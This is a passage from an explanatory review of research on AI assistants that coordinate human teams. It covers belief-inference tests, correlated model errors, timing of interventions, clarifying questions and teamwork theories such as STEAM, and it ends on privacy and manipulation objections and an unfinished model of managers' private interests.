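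Much of Claude's gap comes from the difficulty of scheduling. On another set of 335 cases, it found the best schedule 232 times unaided, 259 times when the researchers gave it the correct beliefs in words, and 283 times when they gave it the beliefs in symbolic form. In some of the remaining errors, its schedules were workable but less efficient than the best ones.

The calendar test also seldom requires a model to take someone else's point of view. In 466 of 485 cases, the schedule that was best in reality was also best given what the person believed. Only the other 19 cases can distinguish a model that uses the person's beliefs from one that ignores them. Gemini solved all 19, Qwen3.5-27B solved 13, Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 10 each, and the two smaller Qwen models solved none. These cases are the most direct evidence of a gap between inferring beliefs and using them, but there are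 very few of them.

In the house, the smaller models mostly failed because they took too little initiative. When Yin and colleagues told the models what the members believed and asked where a member would go to find an object, every model was right at least 99% of the time. But Qwen3.5-9B spent 35 of its 40 games exploring, without assigning any jobs. Beliefs still mattered for success. A simple script that started from the members' beliefs completed 42 of 43 tasks, while one that started from the objects' true locations completed 13.

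The leading models differed widely in how often they recognised out-of-date beliefs, which are the ones a coordinator most needs to notice. Given the story of what had happened in the house, Gemini identified 94% of them, GPT-6.1 Sol 88% and Claude 64%. These figures come from one run per model, with simulated people who remembered everything they saw.

Even correct reasoning about a partner can go wrong if the partner reasons the same way. Suppose Ana and an AI teammate are both heading for room 2. If each predicts the other's move and switches to room 5, they still collide. One of them needs to switch while the other carries on. The agent in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) therefore estimates how many steps ahead its partner is reasoning and adjusts its own reasoning accordingly. When it played *Overcooked* with two conventional programs, it usually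 concluded that they weren't modelling it at all.

### When copies of a model make the same mistake

One possible safeguard is to give each of several AI teammates its own copy of a model, so that if one misreads Ana, another may still read her correctly. Beaumaster and Schrater tested this in October 2026 with GPT-5.4-mini and four Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5).

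The researchers gave the models transcripts of the first two rounds of 250 four-player Hanabi games. Each player followed one of two conventions for hints. Under one, a hint about colour meant "play this card" and a hint about number meant "keep it". The other convention reversed these meanings. The models had to infer which convention each player was using. Each player had three observers, so the researchers took a separate answer from the same model for each observer.

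GPT-5.4-mini misread 32% of the players it had evidence about, and Opus 5.5 misread 11%. But the chance that all three observers misread the same player fell much less, from 16% with GPT-5.4-mini to 9% with Opus 5.5. If the observers' errors had been independent, that chance would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%.

Beaumaster and Schrater express this as the number of independent observers that would fail together equally often:

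$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\ln P(\text{all three wrong})}{\ln P(\text{one wrong})}$$

For Opus 5.5 this is $\ln 0.090/\ln 0.115\approx 1.11$, so using three copies was little better than using one. For GPT-5.4-mini it is 1.64. A weaker model makes some random mistakes that another copy may avoid, but most of a stronger model's mistakes come from situations that mislead every copy. When one answer from Opus 5.5 was wrong, the other three in its sample were also wrong 78% of the time.

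At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) but was no more accurate on these players. Mixing the four Claude models slightly reduced the chance of a joint error, to 7.5%, even though the mixed team was less accurate on average than copies of Opus 5.5.

In Hanabi, one player can often save a card that another has misjudged, but not if both make the same mistake. Shared mistakes matter less in tasks where few mistakes do damage. In a second task, a coordinator assigned jobs to 12 workers after inferring the hidden rule each one followed. Sonnet 5.5 was right about only half of the workers, well below the 66% or more that the researchers calculated it would need if its errors were independent. Its guesses still worked better than leaving the workers alone, because only about 1% of its errors could do serious harm.

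### Deciding when to speak

A coordinator that has identified a problem still has to choose when to mention it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, studied when to speak separately from what to say. They had 89 people hold 35 group chats about research topics or plans for trips and events. Afterwards, the participants wrote factual messages that would have helped and marked the best point in the chat for each one and the range of points they would have accepted.

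The researchers gave these messages to 15 models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3. When the models saw the whole conversation, 57.8% of the time they chose a point that at least one participant considered ideal. When they saw one turn at a time and had to decide whether to speak, as a real assistant would, this fell to 19.0%. They spoke too early for every participant in 46.4% of cases and too late in only 1%.

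People from outside the group who did the same task live did only slightly better, speaking at an ideal point 23.7% of the time and too early 39.7% of the time, so part of the difficulty is predicting where a conversation is going. But the models' reasoning was also weak, since about 93% of their written justifications for speaking were that the message was relevant, and almost none considered whether a later moment would be better.

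A model that repeatedly decides whether to speak is more likely to interrupt too early. If it wrongly decided to speak on 5% of turns, it would have spoken by turn 20 in 64% of conversations. A system that makes a new decision every few seconds therefore needs a very low error rate per decision.

*Speak for Me* (2026) reports the opposite problem in an AI delegate that attends meetings on someone's behalf. The delegate failed mainly by staying silent when it should have spoken. Giving the model more of the transcript didn't solve this, but a structured record of the participants' positions and the unresolved issues helped. The difference may be because the models in Wang and colleagues' study already had a useful message, whereas a delegate first has to notice that there is something to say.

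Another approach is for the assistant to speak only about certain kinds of problem. *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for eight, including a plan with no owner or deadline, a forgotten constraint and a discussion that keeps repeating itself, and stays silent if it finds none. The researchers tested it on 3,244 moments from real and synthetic conversations, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Kimi K2.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. With every model, the system responded more appropriately and interrupted less than the same model did when it simply generated its next reply.

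However, a language model did the scoring, and half of the examples called for an intervention. Real meetings probably need one far less often, so the same system could interrupt too much. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a spoken assistant steps in when the group is missing a checkable fact or has one wrong. Spoken interruptions need more restraint than written ones because they take up time when others could be talking.

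None of these studies shows that better timing improves a team's work. Wang and colleagues measured what participants would have preferred, and a search team might prefer a warning that comes too early to one that comes too late.

### Combining language models with Bayes' rule

Language models are good at generating possible explanations, so several recent systems use them for that and use Bayes' rule to track how well each explanation fits the evidence. An early example, *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025), usually generates three to five plausible intentions for a conversation partner and updates each one's probability after every observation.

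This could help with the main weakness of TARS, its fixed list of possible beliefs. Suppose the list has two explanations for why Ana is avoiding room 2: she thinks Ben has searched it (probability 0.75), or she thinks rubble is blocking the door (0.25). A language model reads her remark about the ceiling and adds a third, that she thinks the room is unsafe. The coordinator gives this a starting probability of 0.2 and reduces the others to 0.6 and 0.2. Ana then waves the robot away from the doorway. If she would do this with probability 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 under the three explanations, in that order, then

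$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{wave})=\frac{0.2\times0.6}{0.6\times0.05+0.2\times0.3+0.2\times0.6}\approx0.57$$

Without the third explanation, the coordinator would have given rubble a probability of 0.67 and told her the door was clear. The new explanation helps only if its starting probability and likelihoods are reasonable, and someone or something still has to supply them.

Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, get the likelihoods from physical movement. Their system helps a person control a robot arm. A language model proposes goals, such as opening the oven, from a description of the scene and revises them as the situation changes. The system then compares the person's control inputs with the movements each goal would require and raises the probability of the goals that match. If none match, it returns full control to the person. In a study with 12 participants,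 the system reduced the time they spent controlling the arm themselves and improved their satisfaction. A coordinator could likewise stay silent when no explanation fits.

The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a language model to propose what the user might want and to score how well each possibility fits the conversation. It uses these scores to judge whether a clarifying question is worth asking. If the model misreads the conversation, the error can affect both the list of possibilities and their scores.

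Goel and colleagues instead use a conventional Bayesian program to track what the partner is doing and a language model to make the plans. The program estimates how likely each action is by assuming that the partner would carry out a subtask the same way the agent would. It checks whether a new action contradicts its current estimate of what the partner is doing before it updates that estimate. If it updated first, the new estimate might already fit the action, and the agent would miss the sign that its plan was out of date.

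*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* reports a small trial in which a robot using GPT-5.4 nano built a structure with a human partner. Each had a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, so the robot had more to infer than the agent in the 2024 burger game. Five participants finished in an average of 5.2 steps when the robot estimated their goal and 6.4 steps when it didn't. Their average trust scores were 84.9 and 81.1, respectively. Five people are too few to show that the estimates caused the improvement. The robot also started with four candidate goals that always included the correct one, so the trial did not test whether a language model would have generated the correct goal itself.

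## Agreeing roles openly and asking when unsure

Ana's team could have avoided the confusion over room 2 without anyone inferring anything. Ben could have said at the start that he would search the room, then told the others when he stopped to help the robot. Since around 1990, some AI researchers have studied which commitments team members should make openly and what they then have to tell each other. More recently, researchers have studied when an assistant should ask a question instead of acting on a guess.

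### Joint intentions

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give the example of two drivers in a convoy. A leads and B follows until B knows his way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and each knows this about the other. These intentions are not enough to keep the convoy together, because nothing in them stops A from driving off if he realises that he doesn't know where B lives. Even considerate drivers can lose each other, because when B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and carry on. B may even avoid pulling over because he expects A to misread it.

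What the drivers lack is a joint commitment. Two people are jointly committed to a goal $p$ when three conditions hold:

- they mutually believe that $p$ is not yet true (mutual belief is like common knowledge, except that it may be false);
- they mutually believe that both of them want $p$;
- until they mutually believe that $p$ is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant, they go on mutually believing that each has $p$ as a "weak goal".

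The definition of a weak goal contains the duty to tell others. For a member $x$ working with $y$, it is

$$WG(x,y,p)=[\neg B_x p\wedge G_x\Diamond p]\;\vee\;[B_x p\wedge G_x\Diamond MB_{xy}\,p]\;\vee\;[B_x\Box\neg p\wedge G_x\Diamond MB_{xy}\Box\neg p]$$

Here $B_x$ means "x believes", $G_x$ means "x has the goal that" and $MB_{xy}$ means "x and y mutually believe". The symbol $\Diamond$ means "at some point" and $\Box\neg p$ means "p will never be true". In words, $x$ is still pursuing $p$, or thinks $p$ has been achieved and wants both of them to believe that, or thinks $p$ is impossible and wants both of them to believe that. Levesque and colleagues prove that a member who privately reaches either conclusion stays committed to making it mutually believed.

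This duty would have helped Ana and Ben even after Ben was distracted, because reporting success can expose a false belief that nobody suspected. If the team was jointly committed to searching room 2, Ben could not just drop the search when he saw Ana come back along the corridor and concluded that she had done it. He would have to tell the others that the room was done, and Ana would reply that she hadn't been in.

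Joint commitment takes effort, because members have to send these reports and keep working on a goal even when they suspect that a partner has given up. Levesque and colleagues argue that continuing is rational because the partner is committed to telling them if the goal is futile, and because the team would break up if everyone quit at the first doubt. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) describes the benefit as a way to share work that can withstand certain failures and misunderstandings. In *Task-Oriented Dialogues As A Consequence Of Joint Activity*, Levesque also uses the theory to derive the frequent confirmations and requests for clarification in ordinary conversation from people's joint intention to complete a task.

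The 1990 theory assumes that members can always reach mutual belief eventually, but a broken radio would prevent this. It also provides no way to tell whether a partner is really committed, so it gives little protection against members who have reasons to misreport.

### SharedPlans and the allocation of roles

A joint commitment to search a building does not settle who takes which room. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, set out what else a group needs, using the example of Kate and Dan making dinner. Kate will make the appetiser, Dan will make lasagne, and they will make dessert together. Their theory, SharedPlans, requires:

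- mutual belief about the recipe, meaning the set of steps that make up the task, even if parts of it are still missing;
- an intention on each person's part that the whole task gets done and that the others succeed in their steps;
- a plan for each step, which belongs to one person or to a subgroup.

Kate doesn't need to know how Dan makes lasagne, but they can't both use the same pan at once. The theory distinguishes intending *to* do something from intending *that* something happens. Kate intends to make the appetiser, which commits her to working out how. She also intends that Dan succeed with the lasagne. This doesn't commit her to working out how to make it, but she must avoid plans that conflict with his, and she has a reason to help him or pass on useful information.

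Grosz and Kraus expect plans to be incomplete most of the time. Kate may have settled on mushroom puffs without choosing a recipe, and the two may not have decided who does some of the steps. If someone can't do an assigned step, the group may have to revise its recipe. An unassigned job is a visible gap in the plan that everyone intends somebody to fill. An assistant that kept such a plan for Ana's team could see that nobody was assigned to room 2, without knowing what anyone believed about the room.

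### How STEAM reassigns a role

Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, turned these theories into a working system called STEAM. He first applied it to a company of simulated attack helicopters in military training exercises, where each helicopter was flown by its own program. The programs originally followed coordination rules written for particular situations, and failed in situations nobody had foreseen. In one exercise, the only scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the company waited because the orders had not assigned anyone to scout. A commander once flew home alone and left the others at the battle position.

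STEAM replaced the special-purpose rules with about 300 general ones. Before a joint step, the leader broadcasts a request, and nobody starts until every member has confirmed. A member who discovers that the step is finished, impossible or irrelevant has to tell the others before stopping, and include whatever information the team needs next. For example, a pilot who sees tanks on the route gives their position and direction so that the others can avoid them.

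The designer also specifies how the members' roles contribute to each step. In an AND-combination every role is necessary, as when scouts survey the battle position while the others wait. In an OR-combination one is enough. A role can also depend on another, as when every helicopter in a formation follows the lead. These relationships let each program work out whether the loss of one member makes the whole step impossible. If it does, the team looks for a substitute:

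1. Each member compares the requirements of the vacant role with its own abilities and those of the others.
2. It rules out any candidate whose present duties are already critical to the team.
3. A remaining candidate takes the role and announces this to the whole team.
4. The substitute drops any old duties that conflict with the new role.

When the orders left out the scouts, this procedure let another group of helicopters volunteer. If no substitute exists, the team jointly declares failure and returns to base, which is better than waiting forever. In the office building, Ana could take over room 2 after finishing room 5, but not if she was holding up a beam that everyone else depended on.

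STEAM agents still have to detect that a teammate has failed. A destroyed helicopter is obvious, but in a simulated football tournament, Tambe's players often could not recognise that a teammate had failed to complete a pass. He could reuse only 38% of STEAM's rules for football, compared with all of them for a second helicopter task. STEAM also gives team members no way to negotiate. When they disagree about the next step, they follow the leader, which a person might refuse to do.

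### When a message is worth sending

If members announced and confirmed everything, they would have little time for anything else. A team of eight needs eight broadcasts just to start one joint step. STEAM therefore compares the cost of a message with the expected cost of leaving it out. A member announces that a step has ended only if

$$\tau\,C_{mt}>C_c$$

where $\tau$ is the probability that the others don't already know, $C_{mt}$ is the cost of the miscoordination that would follow, and $C_c$ is the cost of the message. Suppose Ben has finished a room, a duplicated search would cost the team 10 points, and a radio message costs 1. If there is a 30% chance that the others missed it, silence has an expected cost of 3, so Ben should speak. If they were all standing in the corridor and the chance is 5%, the expected cost is 0.5 and he should stay quiet.

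STEAM's pilots behave the same way. In good visibility they don't report passing a waypoint, since the others have probably noticed and little harm would follow if they hadn't. They do report enemy tanks, even though the others have probably seen those too, because missing them could do serious harm. A pilot that isn't sure the tanks threaten the mission also has to consider the nuisance of a false alarm, so it can send a milder warning that describes the threat without telling everyone to abandon the route. An AI coordinator could likewise choose between "room 2 may still need checking" and "stop and go to room 2".

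Tambe compared this rule with two cruder ones. Cautious teams, which communicated at every opportunity, sent 10 to 20 times as many messages for the same mission, and with more than six attack pilots the simulation could no longer keep up with real time. Reckless teams, which communicated only when the stakes were high, got stuck on the way to the battle. In a transport mission, the reckless team needed only one or two messages, but the mission went wrong when Tambe made the transport helicopters arrive late. A team that succeeds with few messages may therefore just not have faced anything unexpected yet.

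The rule still relies on a guess about what teammates know. STEAM estimates $\tau$ by assuming that teammates in the same place see the same things. This assumption is reasonable for programs with identical sensors but less so for people.

### Sharing only suggested actions

People often convey what they know by proposing what to do. If a friend suggests a restaurant, you can infer that she thinks it is open and reasonably priced. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2024) presents a coordination method built on this idea. At each step, every agent suggests a joint action (one action for each team member) without sharing its observations.

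Suppose Ben suggests that Ana take room 2 while he takes room 5. If he had heard nothing from room 5, he would have suggested that they both go to room 2. Ana can therefore infer that he heard something. An agent using the method does this systematically:

1. It keeps a set of beliefs that each teammate might hold, and expands the set to cover everything the teammate might have just observed.
2. It works out what the teammate would suggest under each belief, and discards the beliefs that don't match the actual suggestion.
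3. It combines the remaining beliefs with its own and chooses a joint action as if the team had pooled its observations.

To combine two beliefs, the method multiplies their probabilities and rescales the results to add up to one. If Ana gives a 70% chance that someone is in room 5 and infers that Ben gives 80%, the combined probability is $0.56/(0.56+0.06)$, or about 90%. This makes sense if they have separate evidence, but the method counts the same evidence twice if both heard the same noise.

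Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the method on standard problems with simulated agents. The table shows average scores for two of these problems, each with two agents. In the first, the agents listen at two doors and try not to open the one with a tiger behind it. In the second, the agents are rovers that collect samples, and every starting situation is equally likely.

| What the agents share | Tiger | Rovers |
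|---|---|---|
| All observations | 59.5 | 23.9 |
| Suggested actions | 58.5 | 19.8 |
| Nothing, but one agent directs both | 34.3 | 16.4 |
| Nothing, and each acts alone | −68.1 | 15.3 |

Suggestions worked almost as well as full sharing in the tiger problem, but less well for the rovers, where the same action could be best under quite different beliefs. When the agents also indicated which part of their policy had produced each suggestion, the rovers' score returned to 23.9.

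The method depends on every agent knowing how the others choose their suggestions, although Asmar and Kochenderfer present it as a natural fit for human-agent teams. It also assumes that sending messages carries no penalty, that messages never get lost, and that everyone follows the final decision. A person might suggest room 5 because it is closer or because she is tired, and an agent that assumed her suggestion was optimal would infer something false about the building. The method reduces the need for inference, but agents still have to make guesses based on their teammates' suggestions instead of their movements.

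### When a question pays

An assistant can also ask. The value of a question comes from the better decision that its answer makes possible, so an answer that would not change the decision has no value. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this old principle of decision theory to AI agents. If the agent acts now, it can expect

$$V(b)=\max_a\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

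where $b(\theta)$ is its probability that the person wants $\theta$ and $U(\theta,a)$ is how good action $a$ would then be. If it asks question $q$ first, it will receive some answer $y$, update its probabilities to $b_y$ and choose the best action on that basis. The net value of the question is

$$\sum_y P(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)\;-\;V(b)\;-\;c$$

which is the expected value of acting after the answer, minus the value of acting now, minus the cost $c$ of asking. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive one.

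Suppose a helper has to take a stretcher to one of two rooms. Reaching the right room is worth 10 points, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking takes time worth 1 point. The person who called for the stretcher knows which room it is, so asking is always worth $10-1=9$ points. If the helper is 60% confident, going straight to the likelier room is worth 6 points on average, so it should ask. At 95% confidence, it should go without asking, because that is worth 9.5 points on average. If $p$ is the helper's confidence, the two options are equal when $10p=9$, which is at 90%.

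That threshold depends on the stakes. If the right room were worth 100 and a question still cost 1, the helper should ask unless it was at least 99% confident. In general, when the wrong choice is worth nothing, the right one is worth $v$, and the answer would be reliable, the helper should ask if $(1-p)v>c$, where $p$ is its confidence in its best guess and $c$ is the cost of asking. STEAM's rule for messages has the same form, comparing the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost with the cost of communicating.

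The value of asking also depends on how reliable the answer is. If the person names the right room only 80% of the time, asking is worth $8-1=7$, and the break-even confidence falls to 70%. Above 80% confidence, the helper would go to the same room whatever the person said, so it shouldn't ask even if asking carried no penalty.

Dong and colleagues used language models to supply the probabilities. The model estimates how likely each possibility is, generates possible answers to several questions and updates its estimates after each answer. They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, with different penalties per question. Their value-of-information method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative asked a question whenever the model's confidence was below a set threshold,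 regardless of the stakes. In a game that mixed guessing animals with diagnoses worth ten times as much, the value-of-information method scored 14.14 and the best threshold scored 11.49, with a penalty of 0.01 per question.

The method evaluates each question only by its own answer, but some questions are useful mainly because they make a better follow-up possible, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out. The answer to "Are you on this floor?" may not identify a room, but the helper can then ask about the rooms on that floor.

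Overconfidence is a more serious weakness. If the helper reports 95% confidence but is right only 60% of the time, it will follow the formula and go ahead without asking, averaging 6 points instead of the 9 it would get by asking.

### Risk-calibrated questions

In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) present Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP), which addresses overconfidence by testing the robot's predictions before it starts work. One of their robots helps a person sort objects into three bins, which might hold vegetables, children's toys and orange things. The robot has to work out the sorting rule from the objects already in the bins. A carrot could go with the vegetables or with the orange things.

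The robot gives each possible intent a confidence score and keeps those above a threshold. It then works out the best action for each one. If they all lead to the same action, it goes ahead, even though it doesn't know what the person wants. If they call for different actions, it asks. For example, if rooms 5 and 6 were at the end of the same corridor, the robot could set off without asking Ana which room she wanted a stretcher in.

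RCIP sets the threshold using a calibration set of 500 example interactions in which the correct intent is known. It tries many thresholds, along with settings that control how spread out the scores are, and keeps only the combinations that pass a statistical test. With the settings used in the experiments, there is at least a 99% chance that the calibration works, meaning that the robot's set of actions will leave out the best one in no more than 15% of new tasks. This guarantee holds however poor the original confidence scores are, because the robot asks more often when they are poor.

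The user can also limit how often the robot asks. Sometimes no setting satisfies both this limit and the limit on missed actions, and RCIP then returns none. In tasks with several steps, a wrong action can lead to situations unlike those in the calibration set, so the guaranteed limit on asking is the sum of the two limits. A 15% limit on missed actions and a 30% limit on asking guarantee only that the robot will ask in at most 45% of tasks.

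RCIP's guarantee has several other conditions:

- New tasks and people must come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. A robot calibrated in one household has no guarantee in another.
- The limit is an average over all tasks, so the robot could fail much more often with one person if it failed less often with others.
- The person's intent must be on a finite list, and she must be able to explain it when asked.
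- It covers the choice of action, not whether the robot's arm carries it out correctly.

In a simulated house, where a robot had to anticipate which object a person would go to next, RCIP succeeded in 86% of tasks and asked for help in 34%. KnowNo, an earlier method with fewer adjustable settings, had the same success rate but asked in 48%. Without help, the robot succeeded in 73%. With the physical sorting robot, RCIP succeeded in 85% of tasks but asked at least once in 95%, compared with 96% for KnowNo. The sorting robot met its target mostly by asking, so a guaranteed success rate does not ensure that a robot can work usefully on its own.

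### How well AI agents ask

Recent language models differ widely in how much they benefit from asking questions. *LHAW* (2026) tested AI agents on long tasks with information removed. On a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 22 percentage points when it could ask the user, and solved 91% of the tasks within three attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score when models couldn't ask, at 79%, but gained nothing from being able to ask. Models that asked selectively tended to gain more from each question. On simulated office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18% of trials and had the largest gain per question of any model on any benchmark in the study.

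An assistant needs to choose its questions well, because asking more of them does not reliably help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 700 programming tasks with missing information and found that performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions. The extra answers filled the agent's context with irrelevant or unusable information, and the user had to do more work.

Instructions alone don't seem to fix this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to clarify either did so on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes a similar preference for safe, generic questions to the lack of a signal that rewards reducing uncertainty. Li and colleagues therefore train a model with two rewards. To teach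 the model what to ask, one reward measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. The other depends on whether the original query was ambiguous, so the model learns when to ask.

Each of these agents serves one user, who usually knows what she wants. A team's assistant also has to decide whom to ask, and the person it asks may be the one with the false belief.

### The cost of asking and the case for inference

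Every question takes time from someone who may be doing something more urgent. On a shared radio channel it takes everyone's attention, so a ten-second exchange in a team of ten can use 100 seconds of people's time. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' burger game complained about the extra work. Tambe had to set the penalty for sending a message by hand, as did Dong and colleagues. If interrupting the stretcher's caller really deserved a penalty of 5 instead of 1, the break-even point would fall from 90% to 50%, and with only two rooms the helper should never ask.

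Researchers who favour inference can also point out that an agent can learn from its teammates' behaviour without asking them anything. The Bayesian Delegation agents shared a kitchen without exchanging messages, whereas EPike penalises every question.

A helper also needs inference to decide whether to ask. The value of a question depends on how confident the helper is, STEAM's rule depends on what teammates probably know, and RCIP depends on a prediction of what the person wants. The sorting robot predicts this poorly, so it asks almost every time. Better inference would let it ask less often without failing more often.

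A question also reveals only what the person believes. If the assistant asks Ana whether room 2 is done, she will sincerely say yes, though an assistant that had watched the door would know she was wrong. But Ana is the best source on her own intentions and reasons. If the assistant asks an open question about why she is staying out of room 2, she can mention the cracking ceiling. Dong and colleagues restrict their agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to keep the calculation manageable, so it could ask Ana whether rubble was blocking the door and learn only that it wasn't.

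## The case against letting an AI supervise a team

Some researchers think an AI assistant should not monitor teammates and decide what they should hear, even if it always knows what they believe. They would give the team better tools and leave the coordination to people.

### Tool or teammate

Groom and Nass (2007) challenged the assumption that robots would succeed as teammates. Drawing on research into human teams, they argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people might find them untrustworthy and reject them. They also offered guidelines for organising groups of people and robots in other ways.

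Part of this argument is out of date. Language models can now keep track of what several people know, as the calendar tests showed. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tests wider skills, such as taking initiative and handling conflict. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 82.2, and the leading models rarely did anything unsafe when pressured to. Remaining failures included not mentioning an obvious problem, such as a teammate who quietly needed help.

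The point about a sense of self is harder to test. If Ben leaves a room unsearched, he has to face Ana afterwards, and he may be in danger himself. That gives her a reason to rely on him that she doesn't have with a program.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to building AI teammates at all. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that the teammate metaphor misleads designers into imitating people, and that they should instead build powerful tools that people direct and remain responsible for. He also argues that more automation need not reduce human control. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer sees a preview and decides when to take the picture.

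For Ana's team, such a tool might be a shared map that shows which rooms anyone has entered. It could use the same sensors as an AI coordinator without estimating what anybody believes. Ana and Ben would both see that room 2 was still unsearched. The map wouldn't help if they were too busy to look at it, which is the best argument for an assistant that speaks up. But a coordinator should have to do better than the map to justify its closer attention to people. The Socratic trial had no comparison group that used a tool of this kind.

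Calling an AI a "teammate" can affect how people treat its work. SUCCESS's *Calling Your AI a Teammate Is a Bigger Problem Than You Think* (2026) reports research showing that managers check AI-generated work far less closely when it carries an employee label. *What's in a Name?* (2026) observes that the term "teammate" has spread faster than evidence about its impact.

Ten researchers argued at the BritCHI conference in London in November 2026 that the choice between "tool" and "teammate" combines separate questions about what a system does, how people experience it, and what role and responsibilities it should have. RC Trust, the research centre of two of the ten, describes their paper, *Beyond the Dichotomy of Tool vs. Teammate*, in *Tool or Team-Mate?*. The answers to these questions can differ. An AI coordinator might be able to tell Ana where to go, and she might experience it as a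 boss even if her employer calls it a tool. Neither fact determines whether it should be allowed to order her into a damaged room.

The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments, but it clarifies what better software could achieve. Greater accuracy does not by itself, however, give anyone a reason to accept being watched or directed by a system.

### Close observation

An AI needs detailed information about people to infer their beliefs. Between them, the systems described so far record what is in front of people, which way they are facing, what they say and how they move. A team leader might see some of this, but no leader could remember all of it.

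The assistant's inferences can also be more sensitive than the recordings, and this objection grows stronger as the inferences become more accurate. A coordinator can use "Ana wrongly thinks Ben has searched room 2" for about a minute, but if the entry is kept on file, it becomes evidence that Ana failed to check. A year of such entries would show an employer how often each person misunderstood, hesitated or forgot. The assistant might also infer that Ana is avoiding the room because she is afraid, which she might not have told her manager.

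Being observed can also change how people behave. People who expect their mistakes to be recorded may hide their doubts or avoid asking basic questions. The coordinator would then have less honest evidence, and team members would lose one of the ordinary ways they discover misunderstandings themselves.

Consent is difficult in a team. An employee may not feel free to refuse, and her refusal would not stop inferences about her. As in the marker experiment, evidence about one member changes the estimates for the others, so a coordinator could infer much about Ana from what Ben did and said to her. Bystanders, who could include patients in a hospital or a rescue, may never have had a choice. *Futuring Social Assemblages* (2026), a design study with 24 participants, found privacy harms to people who were involved through someone else's use of AI.

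Defenders of coordinators can reply that dangerous work already involves close supervision, and that a rescue worker may prefer being filmed to missing a victim. Coordinators can also collect much less data. A sensor on the door of room 2 would show whether anyone had been inside, and a SharedPlans system could detect an unassigned room without estimating anyone's beliefs. The software could delete its estimates when the task ended and give managers no access to them.

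An AI that observes people less usually has to ask them more questions, though, which takes up their time. A designer could include privacy in the calculation from the previous section by counting observation as a harm that asking a question avoids. Somebody would have to decide how much weight to give that harm, and the people being observed have the best claim to a say in it. Any legal rules on monitoring workers would set only the minimum protection.

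### Influence over what people believe

A message meant to correct Ana's belief also influences what she does next. If the message is wrong, she may lose a doubt that would have protected her. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong.

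With AI available, participants almost stopped saying that they didn't know. They answered more questions but were correct about a third as often as people without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. The pattern was the same whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised mistakes, participants relied on the AI less but still admitted uncertainty far less often than people without it.

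These experiments show that letting people ignore advice is a weak safeguard. If Ana were unsure whether room 2 was clear, she might open the door and look, but if the coordinator told her it was clear, she would probably walk past. The experiments don't show how often an AI would mislead people, because the advice was wrong by design.

A coordinator also has to choose which beliefs to correct, and that choice depends on somebody's objective. EPike's objective is to complete the task, which is reasonable when everyone wants it done the same way. At work, the employer who pays for the system may want something different from the people who use it.

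### When workers have private interests

*Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) analyses this conflict mathematically. In its model, two regional managers each know whether their own region should expand or cut back. Each also privately wants a stronger or weaker response than headquarters does. An AI knows the company-wide forecast, which determines how large the response should be. It first publishes some or all of the forecast, then passes each manager's report to the other unchanged. Each manager then decides what to do.

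Manager $i$'s preferred action is

$$D_i=X_i(h\theta+\beta T_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the forecast and $h$ is how strongly the firm wants to respond to it. The direction $X_i$ is $+1$ for expanding and $-1$ for cutting back. $T_i$ is $+1$ if she wants a stronger response than the firm does and $-1$ if she wants a weaker one, and $\beta$ is the size of the disagreement. Her loss is a weighted average of two squared gaps, one between her action and her target $D_i$, with weight $1-\gamma$, and one between her action and the other manager's, with weight $\gamma$. A higher $\gamma$ makes matching the other manager more important. The firm's loss has the same form, but its target leaves out $\beta T_i$.

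In the main version of the model, everyone agrees on the direction, so the managers can report it honestly. It is harder for them to be honest about how strong a response they want, because a colleague adjusts only partly to what she hears. A manager who wants a moderate response may get closer to it by claiming to want a strong one.

Take $h=\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.2$. If the forecast is 1.1, a moderate manager in an expanding region wants an action of 0.1, while one who favours a strong response wants 2.1. Pretending to be the second kind would make her colleague overreact, so the moderate manager tells the truth. If the forecast is 1.3, the two preferred actions are 0.3 and 2.3. Exaggerating now works better than honesty. The switch happens at

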